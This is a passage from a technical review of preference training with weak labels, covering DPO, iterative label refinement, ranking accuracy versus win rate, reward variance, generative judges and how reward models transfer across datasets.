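A trainer could also set $\beta$ separately for different pairs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar method, β-DPO, which uses the implicit reward margins to adjust $\beta$ to the quality of the pairs. Most methods for finding wrong labels in a fixed pool rely on the same margins, so β-DPO probably also handles systematic errors poorly.

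### How far can a given number of comparisons take a policy?

The safe distance depends on the quantity of labels as well as their quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit by assuming that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ answers is then on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ better than a typical one. Picking the best of $N$ has a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is close to $\log N$ when $N$ is large. A KL divergence of $K$ can therefore gain about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

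That requires knowing which answer is best. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others, which puts a second ceiling on the gain. Together the two limits are

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate for the prompt at hand. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't help, and in practice it risks overoptimisation. The ceiling rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

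The experiments support this fairly well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt. The best gold score at each data size followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. The fit was only a little looser when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of them disagreed with the gold score.

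Those wrong labels average out as the data grow, but errors from an annotator's blind spots don't, so the formula is too optimistic for the annotators Ye and colleagues simulate. Aouad and colleagues also optimised by picking or reweighting finished answers, leaving policy training and labels from real people to future work.

### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues propose to take the comparisons out of preference training altogether and use them to edit the demonstrations. They call the method iterative label refinement (ILR), where "label" means a demonstration. Each round goes as follows:

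1. Split the prompts and their demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on.
4. Show the annotator the existing demonstration and the new answer for each prompt, and ask which is better.
5. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset. If the annotator accepts more than that, keep the replacements it is most confident about.
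6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

In the simulations, the method considered only new answers that differed in substance from the old ones, such as a different final number on GSM8K or a different query result on BIRD, so annotators never used a replacement on an answer that was only reworded.

The third step deals with memorisation. A model that has trained on a prompt tends to repeat the demonstration it saw, including any mistakes, which leaves the annotator with nothing to choose between. On a prompt it hasn't seen, the model relies on what it learned in general, and the first-stage results showed that its answer is often better than the annotator's own. Cross-labelling doesn't protect against an error that runs through the whole dataset, because both copies of the model learn it.

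The last step deals with errors that build up over rounds. DPO continues from the previous round's weights, so whatever the student learned from a false label stays in the model until later training removes it. ILR discards those weights, so once a bad demonstration has left the dataset, it can affect the next student only through the answers that earlier models wrote.

This also makes a wrong comparison less harmful. In DPO, a false label trains the student to favour the worse answer over the better one, and with a small $\beta$ this preference can keep growing for a long time. In ILR, a false label replaces one demonstration among thousands with a worse one, and the student only learns to imitate the dataset as a whole. ILR therefore does not need a penalty for drift. After one round, the ILR students had moved considerably further from the starting model than the DPO students, without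 the loss of accuracy that DPO suffered at low $\beta$.

How good does the annotator have to be? Ye and colleagues say that the dataset improves as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the new answers. Suppose replacement would correct a mistake on $g$ prompts and introduce one on $b$ prompts, and the annotator judges both kinds with accuracy $a$. The number of correct demonstrations then changes by $ag - (1-a)b$, which is positive when

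$$a > \frac{b}{g+b}.$$

With $g = 120$ and $b = 90$, an accuracy of 43% is enough. If the new answers are worse than the old ones, so that $g = 90$ and $b = 120$, the annotator needs 57%. The annotator may therefore not be accurate enough in later rounds, when most of the easy corrections are done and $g$ shrinks.

In the simulations, the accuracy of ILR's GSM8K demonstrations rose steadily over the rounds, and ILR beat DPO in all four settings. With oracle comparisons, the demonstrations came close to the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes exceeded it. With weak comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter student gained at most about 3.5 points on GSM8K, judging by the range of the plotted scores. ILR helped the 70-billion-parameter student more on the same task, and the researchers take this as a sign that the method benefits from scale. But the annotator had also grown,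 from 2 to 7 billion parameters, so better comparisons may explain the larger gain.

A control experiment tested whether the comparisons were needed. The researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations in each round with new answers, without asking the annotator, and performance got worse. This is somewhat surprising, because if the new answers are better on average, replacing demonstrations at random should still raise the dataset's accuracy a little. In the example above, replacing a random 15% would correct 18 demonstrations and spoil 13.5. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause was model collapse, a decline that other researchers have seen in models trained repeatedly on uncurated model output. Another possibility is that the new answers were no better than the ones they replaced, and that the annotator's choices supplied the whole improvement.

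### Hurried people instead of small models

The researchers repeated the comparison with paid workers and the 70-billion-parameter student. Workers spent one to two minutes writing a demonstration for each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and their answers were mostly shorter than GPT-4's. Other workers made 1,000 quick comparisons for each method in each of two rounds. This time, ILR could replace at most 10% of the demonstrations, or 100, per round.

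ILR improved the student quickly in both rounds. DPO with a large $\beta$ improved it slowly, and DPO with a small $\beta$ improved it quickly at first and then levelled off. All the win rates were between roughly 40% and 50%. The AlpacaEval test set has 805 questions, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

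The workers had compared answers from the run with $\beta = 0.1$, and the researchers reused those comparisons for the other values of $\beta$. In the second round, the students trained with those other values therefore learned from answers that a different model had written. This may explain part of the levelling off, since DPO often works better with fresh answers from the model being trained.

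The results looked most like the simulations with reliable comparisons, since everyday answers are fairly easy to compare even in a hurry. But with the oracle, a smaller $\beta$ was always better, whereas here the students with a small $\beta$ stalled, so the workers' comparisons were probably between the two simulated extremes in reliability. The study is good evidence that ILR can repair hasty demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about the case that motivated the work, where the person comparing the answers can't tell which is right.

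Workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the prompts, which left plenty of candidates for replacement. They chose model answers less often in the second round. Either the student had stopped producing clearly better answers, leaving ILR with fewer corrections to make, or its answers had become harder for a hurried reader to assess, making the annotators less accurate.

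### Which part of the method makes the difference?

Unlike DPO, ILR trains by imitation, starts from fresh weights in each round, and compares a new answer with an old demonstration rather than with another new answer. It also uses more computation, since every round fine-tunes two models on half the data each and a third on all of it. Because ILR selects replacements by annotator confidence, comparing it with DPO can't separate the effect of selection from that of the new training objective. The experiments don't show whether confident replacements are any better than a random sample of the accepted ones.

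Two further runs would help separate these factors. The first would train a fresh student to imitate the answers the annotator chose during DPO. If that student did as well as ILR, ILR's advantage would come from the training objective and the fresh start. The second would run DPO on ILR's comparisons, with the preferred version of each demonstration as the chosen answer and the other version as the rejected one.

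The comparison also covers only DPO and several of its variants. Ye and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test the older method, which uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives some idea of what might happen there, though it studies noisy rewards for reasoning problems, not comparisons. With small Llama models, reinforcement learning on noisy rewards did not meaningfully improve the plain base model, even after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The best results came from a model given extra pretraining on relevant text and then fine-tuned on demonstrations with the reasoning written out. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without the reasoning helped much less. The quality of the demonstrations may therefore determine whether later training can make use of weak feedback, which fits the case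 for repairing them first. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar combination, several rounds of ILR followed by preference training, but haven't tried it.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what rewriting weak answers can achieve. They study a simpler kind of refinement, in which a strong model reads the weak answers as examples and writes new ones, and no one compares the two. They assume that the strong model already knows several ways of answering, including the right one, and has to infer from the weak answers which one the trainer wants. If it infers wrongly for 10% of prompts, 10% of the rewritten answers follow the wrong approach, and relabelling more prompts doesn't lower that share. They prove that neither this method nor direct training on weak answers converges to the right behaviour,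 however much data the trainer collects. A procedure that estimates the inference errors and corrects for them would converge, but they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks.

Unlike their model, ILR gets new information about which answers are right from the annotator's comparisons. How much information the comparisons add depends on whether the annotator can recognise the mistakes. If a small model makes an error in its demonstrations and also misses that error when it compares answers, the comparisons give no basis for replacing those demonstrations.

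## Why can a model that ranks answers better write worse ones?

DPO compares two answers at a time, but the policy can also write answers outside that pair. Training can rank the two answers correctly and still make the policy more likely to write a third, worse one. This can happen even when every label is correct, so correcting the labels wouldn't prevent it.

### Three measures and three answers

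Researchers use three measures to judge whether preference training has worked:

- Pairwise accuracy compares the two answers' scores from a reward model or, for a DPO-trained policy, their implicit rewards.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy is more likely to write the preferred answer than the other one. It uses the policy's current probabilities and ignores the reference model.
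- Answer quality depends on what the policy writes when it gets a prompt. The usual measure is win rate.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A (good), B (mediocre) and C (poor). The training data contain one pair, with A chosen and B rejected. The table shows the policy's probabilities at the start and after either of two possible training runs. Win rates are against the starting policy, with ties counted as half a win.

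| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Run 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Run 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 61% |

After run 1, the policy is ten times as likely to write A as B, so it ranks the pair correctly. But it writes C 89% of the time. Run 2 produces a much better policy with the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward margin is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ after either run, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585.

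In a real model, C stands for all the text outside the training pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, cite several earlier findings that DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. When that happens, some other text must become more likely, and the loss does not ensure that this text is good.

### How often does DPO correct a ranking?

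Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of then-popular open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four of them ranked only 40 to 42% of pairs correctly. This is partly because preferred answers tend to be longer, and models assign lower probabilities to longer answers. With an adjustment for length, the same models scored 53 or 54%.

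Perfect training would do far better. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Over a long answer, however, small differences in token probability compound. If both answers have 200 tokens and the reference model gives each token of the better one a probability 2% lower on average, it favours the worse answer by 57 to 1 before training, and training barely offsets this. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces $\alpha$ to 0.56 and the multiplier to 11, which is enough to offset a difference of only 1.2% per token.

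Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have given the four models a ranking accuracy of 93 to 99% on AlpacaFarm. To see why real training falls so far short, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly at the start. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

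The DPO gradient explains this. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the implicit reward margin reaches $\beta c$. If $c = 30$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has to reach 3, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047, so training on the pair nearly stops before the ranking changes. While the margin is between 0 and 3, the implicit reward favours the chosen answer but the policy still gives the rejected one a higher probability, so the pair counts as correct for pairwise accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy.

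Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate during one pass of training, using a GPT-4 judge and 500 prompts. Both rose at first. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so anyone watching only the loss would have trained for too long.

In a second experiment, they varied the influence of the reference model in the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when that influence was strong. The researchers suspect that widening the margins too far damages writing abilities the model learned in its first stage of training. They tested the link with win rate on only one small model and one dataset, so the two measures may stop moving together at a quite different point for other models or datasets.

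### The case for judging a policy by its own answers

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a policy that follows from preference data without further assumptions. They set two requirements for such a measure. If the policy always writes one answer and its opponent always writes another, the policy's score must rise with the probability that the annotator prefers its answer. And each answer must count in proportion to how often the policy writes it, with the same rule for prompts and for the opponent's answers. They prove that every measure meeting both requirements has the form

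$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any function that rises with its input. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Pairwise accuracy and ranking accuracy do not meet the second requirement when the test pairs come from a fixed dataset. After run 1 in the example, the policy writes A or B only 11% of the time, yet its score depends entirely on the A–B pair. Zhang and Ranganath also show that a better DPO objective value does not guarantee a higher win rate, and recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO-trained policy by win rate instead of loss.

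Their conclusion depends on whose preferences $P$ describes. If it describes a weak annotator's, a policy can score higher by copying that annotator's mistakes, as with pairwise accuracy. The second requirement is also open to dispute, because a developer who worries about rare but dangerous answers may want them to count for more than their frequency alone would imply.

Training directly for win rate does not solve the problem either. Zhang and Ranganath find that these methods, which include the older recipe with a reward model and reinforcement learning, do worse in practice than the theory suggests. They blame the difficulty of the optimisation, which affects results more than the choice among their objectives.

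### Recognising a good answer without being able to write it

An explicit reward model scores an answer by applying an added layer to the network's internal representation of it. An implicit reward model, as in DPO, uses the change in the answer's log-probability as the score. Both can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but earlier studies found that implicit reward models tend to have lower pairwise accuracy.

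Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts one suggested explanation, that it has to learn both. The model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer less than once in six million attempts.

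They confirmed this with the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a network of points joined by lines, which is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes reached 99.3% pairwise accuracy on new networks using its implicit reward, slightly above the 98.0% of an explicit reward model. However, it wrote no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

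Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy of implicit reward models to their dependence on exact wording. If training raises the probability that an answer begins with "Yes", an answer that begins with "Certainly" may become less likely even though it means the same, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one. An explicit reward model scores an answer using its internal representation, which is often similar for answers with similar meanings.

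In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preferences on the new wording.

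The difference was smaller on ordinary data, and it didn't always favour explicit models. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
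| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models did better in one case, when they were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

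Afzali and colleagues found a similar gap when they chose how to train their weak annotators. They trained OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same human labels, both as scorers with an added output layer and with DPO. Averaged over both models and three sets of HH-RLHF data, the scorers agreed with human labels on 64.8% of new pairs and the DPO-trained models on 53.8%, not much better than guessing. Training by imitation before DPO raised agreement only to 54.9%. The scorers were also quicker to train.

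Part of this gap may come from how Afzali and colleagues measured the DPO models' preferences. Their formula compares the probabilities of the two answers directly, without dividing each by the reference model's probability. If the experiments used this formula, the 53.8% is a ranking accuracy, and it is low for the reasons Chen and colleagues give. Tao and Li, who used the change in log-probability, got 60.6% agreement from a DPO-trained OPT-125M on the same family of data. Afzali and colleagues' comparison supports using a separate scorer as an annotator, but it doesn't show that the DPO-trained models would write worse answers, because they didn't test the models' writing.

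Dependence on wording could also affect which training pairs get selected. Many selection rules, including those of Ko, Cho and their colleagues, rank pairs by implicit reward margin. A large margin may mean that the chosen answer is phrased like earlier chosen answers, whatever its quality.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's answers more likely if they score above average. If all the scores are nearly equal, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly.

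Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of the scores by the reward variance,

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy writes. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is the same but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

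They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. In the example, this minimum time is about 22 times as long. Under simplified conditions, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to one good answer.

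To test the theory, the team trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, treating its scores as the truth. The training sets differed in how many prompts had answers written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The remaining prompts used UltraFeedback's existing answers. The team also made a reward model that was perfectly accurate but would train the policy slowly, by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

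| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM was also the measure of success.

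After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the policy's improvement was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers and improvement was −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and accuracy looks harmful partly because they include the artificially squeezed one.

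The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the less accurate reward models, the true quality of answers stopped rising sooner and could then fall. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given quality with less drift from the starting policy.

Among four public reward models, the one that most improved true quality also varied with the starting policy. One of the four produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to improve true quality the most.

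Small score gaps are mainly a problem for reinforcement learning. They don't matter when a reward model only labels pairs for DPO, because a gap of 0.01 produces the same label as a gap of 1. They also don't matter when a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, a case where Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is always optimal.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

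Accuracy can also be a poor guide when only the labels matter. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that read two stories and name the better one. "Answer-only" judges gave their verdict directly and were trained to imitate correct verdicts. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

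The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, called Gold, on pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. Gold's choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers then used Gold to label other pairs, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. In the main experiment, each policy trained with DPO on fresh pairs of its own stories, labelled by one of the smaller judges. Gold then compared stories from the trained policies to give each policy an Elo rating, as used in chess.

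Thinking judges agreed with Gold on more held-out pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale would mean winning about two-thirds of direct contests. In five of the eight comparisons, the gap was larger than the sampling uncertainty from the contests, though the researchers did not repeat the training runs. Policies trained by thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 points on average by the end, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

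The same thing happened within one judge's training run. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge agreed with Gold on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Large differences in held-out accuracy were still informative. Judges trained for the task were much more accurate than the same models without that training, and they produced policies with higher peak ratings. With 4-billion-parameter answer-only judges, the peak rating was 961 when the judge had this training and 476 when it did not.

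Gold may have favoured the answer-only judges, because it is an answer-only judge from the same model family. When a different and larger model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the model trained with an answer-only judge 42 times, which is too close to an even split to confirm the advantage. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the model trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line. Because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, the results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge less useful for training other models.

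Raychev and colleagues also found that Gold gave the highest ratings to policies trained with the smallest $\beta$ they tested, which allows the most drift. But in Chen's experiment, win rate fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The results may differ because Chen's policy trained on a fixed set of answers, while Raychev's kept receiving labels on its own new stories. In the earlier example, a policy that starts to write C more often will soon have C in its training pairs, where the judge can reject it.

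### Can held-out pairs guide the choice of training data?

A trainer who compares selection rules by pairwise accuracy usually takes the held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. The winning rule may then be the best for judging that dataset's answers but poor for improving the policy's own. Of the five training sets that Razin and colleagues compared, the one with no policy-written pairs gave the highest accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback answers (76.2%) but the lowest on the policy's own answers (58.7%). They report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers and low accuracy on the policy's own work poorly for training, and tend to raise the policy's scores without improving its answers.

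In the three-answer example, if the starting policy writes two different answers to the prompt, C is one of them 73% of the time. A trainer who selects only A–B pairs, because they raise accuracy on held-out A–B pairs, removes every comparison that would teach the policy to avoid C. Testing accuracy on answers from the current policy would reveal part of the problem, but the results of Raychev and colleagues suggest that the trainer should also have a separate judge check what the finished policy writes.

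None of the papers discussed here applies several selection rules to the same weak labels and reports both pairwise accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers. Afzali and colleagues evaluated their filters only by the generated answers, and Zhao and Jun did not train a policy. Razin and colleagues come closest, reporting both results for each of five training sets. However, their labels came from the reference scorer itself, and the sets differed in who wrote the answers, not in which pairs a rule selected from one pool.

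The existing evidence fits a weak positive correlation between ranking and writing ability better than a trade-off. Both improved early in Chen's training run, and large gains in judge accuracy went with better policies in Raychev's experiments. Small differences in accuracy predicted little about policy quality, partly because accuracy doesn't measure the spread of the scores or the answers the policy writes. The clearest case of one measure rising while the other fell came late in DPO training on a fixed set of pairs, and a trainer could have avoided it by stopping earlier.

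## Do gains from weak labels carry over to other preference datasets?

Researchers usually measure pairwise accuracy on pairs held out from the training dataset. These pairs are new to the student, but they have the same source of prompts, style of answer and kind of annotator as the training pairs. A student can therefore score well by learning patterns specific to that dataset, such as how long its preferred answers tend to be. Testing on pairs from another dataset shows whether the student has learned something more general.

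Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* and concluded that students trained on weak labels can look successful on the dataset they were trained on and still transfer poorly. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, that the student's advantage over its annotator usually carries over and that most of the lost accuracy comes from the change of dataset, which also hurts students trained without weak labels.

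### Six datasets in two groups

The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens:

| Dataset | Group | Prompt length | Chosen answer's length | Chosen answer is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 182 | 275 | 56% |
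| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The datasets are also labelled differently. The two Anthropic datasets, both parts of HH-RLHF, record a person's choice between two answers. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4. Because the datasets differ in several ways at once, the experiment can't show which difference causes a loss of accuracy.

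The training follows the weak-to-strong design of Burns and colleagues. For each dataset, a small model learned from the original labels on half of the training pairs, then labelled the other half for a larger student. The student, a reward model, then ranked test pairs from its own dataset and from the other two in its group, without further training. The team used two model families, Llama (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen (1.7 and 8 billion), so each method had 12 students and 24 tests on other datasets.

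### Measuring the gain

Le and colleagues use three measures, all in percentage points:

- Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's accuracy minus the annotator's on the dataset that both trained on.
- Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is the same difference on another dataset. OOD stands for "out of distribution".
- Net Transfer Score (NTS) is the AOG minus a penalty if the student does worse than the annotator on their own dataset. The penalty equals the shortfall.

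One Llama student scored 71.91% on HelpSteer3, where its annotator scored 74.03%, so its WRG is −2.12. On Anthropic Helpful, the student scored 61.02% and the annotator 52.96%, so its AOG is 8.06. Adding the two gives an NTS of 5.94. The AOG is large mainly because the annotator was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, where the student still ranked almost four in ten pairs wrongly.

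The paper also reports the performance gap recovered, which can be very misleading when the gap is small. One Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF has a figure of 1537.5%. The annotator scored 87.97%, the student 89.20%, and a student trained on the original labels 88.05%. The student therefore gained 1.23 points, and the gap it was supposed to close was 0.08 points:

$$\frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375.$$

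The test set has 1,222 pairs, so a difference of 0.08 points is one pair. The figure would have been about 250% if the student trained on the original labels had ranked five more pairs correctly, and negative if it had ranked two fewer correctly.

### How much carried over?

The table averages the paper's accuracies over all 12 students for each method. It shows how far they scored above or below their annotators:

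| Training | On the student's own dataset | On other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, ordinary loss | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Weak labels, added confidence term | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| SEAM | −6.5 | +0.8 |
| Weak labels with anchoring | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Original labels | +2.2 | +3.6 |

SEAM has the strong model write a rationale for each comparison, and the weak model then chooses the label. Anchoring is the paper's own method.

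With the ordinary loss, students beat their annotators in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, and their average margin was larger than on their own dataset. Even so, students trained on another dataset's original labels were on average 5.22 points less accurate than a student trained on the test dataset's original labels. Replacing those labels with weak ones lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points on average, about the same as the 1.01-point drop from weak labels on the student's own dataset.

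Some individual results were worse. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3's weak labels scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored lower on Anthropic Helpful, at 61.0% compared with 79.3% on HelpSteer3. Weak labels therefore lowered the score by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 and 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful.

The transfer failure that Le and colleagues highlight is less convincing. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 1.48 points over its annotator on that dataset but only 0.52 on RAIL. The RAIL gain is 5 of 973 test pairs, too few to say much about transfer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same student gained 2.05 points, more than on Anthropic Harmless.

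The accuracies may also be less certain than the paper suggests. It describes them as means over three random seeds, but all 36 PKU-SafeRLHF accuracies in its full results correspond to a whole number of correctly classified test pairs. The mean number over three runs usually wouldn't be whole, so these figures may come from single runs.

### A confidence term is not a filter

Unlike the confidence filter that Afzali and colleagues tested, the method in the second row of the table keeps every pair. It adds a term to the loss that encourages the student to make confident predictions of its own. Burns and colleagues designed it to stop the student from copying the annotator's errors. When the research group EleutherAI tested several such changes to weak-to-strong training, only a version of this term showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

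Students trained with the term did worse than their annotators in 5 of the 24 tests on other datasets, by at most 1.72 points. In one of these tests, on Anthropic Harmless, the Qwen student with the 1537.5% figure scored 0.39 points below its annotator. Le and colleagues once call this method "filtering", but they removed no pairs. Their experiment therefore can't support their conclusion that filtering weak labels doesn't reliably improve transfer.

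### Keeping the student close to its starting point

A large model's first stage of training may already give it a general sense of what makes an answer good. Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset's weak labels replaces part of this with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

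$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\big(D(x,y_1) + D(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ is the ordinary loss on the weak labels, and $D(x,y)$ is the average squared difference between the numbers that the student and the frozen copy produce in their last layer as they read answer $y$. DPO penalises drift in the probability of writing an answer, while this term penalises drift in how the model represents it. An earlier paper, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), also constrained a reward model's internal representations and tested the model on other preference datasets.

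Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other methods trained on weak labels. This count overstates anchoring's advantage because many of the comparisons count the same result twice. A student's NTS equals its AOG if it does at least as well as its annotator on their own dataset, and every anchored student did. By accuracy alone, anchoring was best in 11 of the 24 tests on other datasets.

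The researchers also checked whether simpler restraints work as well. The table shows gains over the annotator for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
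| Original labels | 5.31 | 8.02 | 9.61 |

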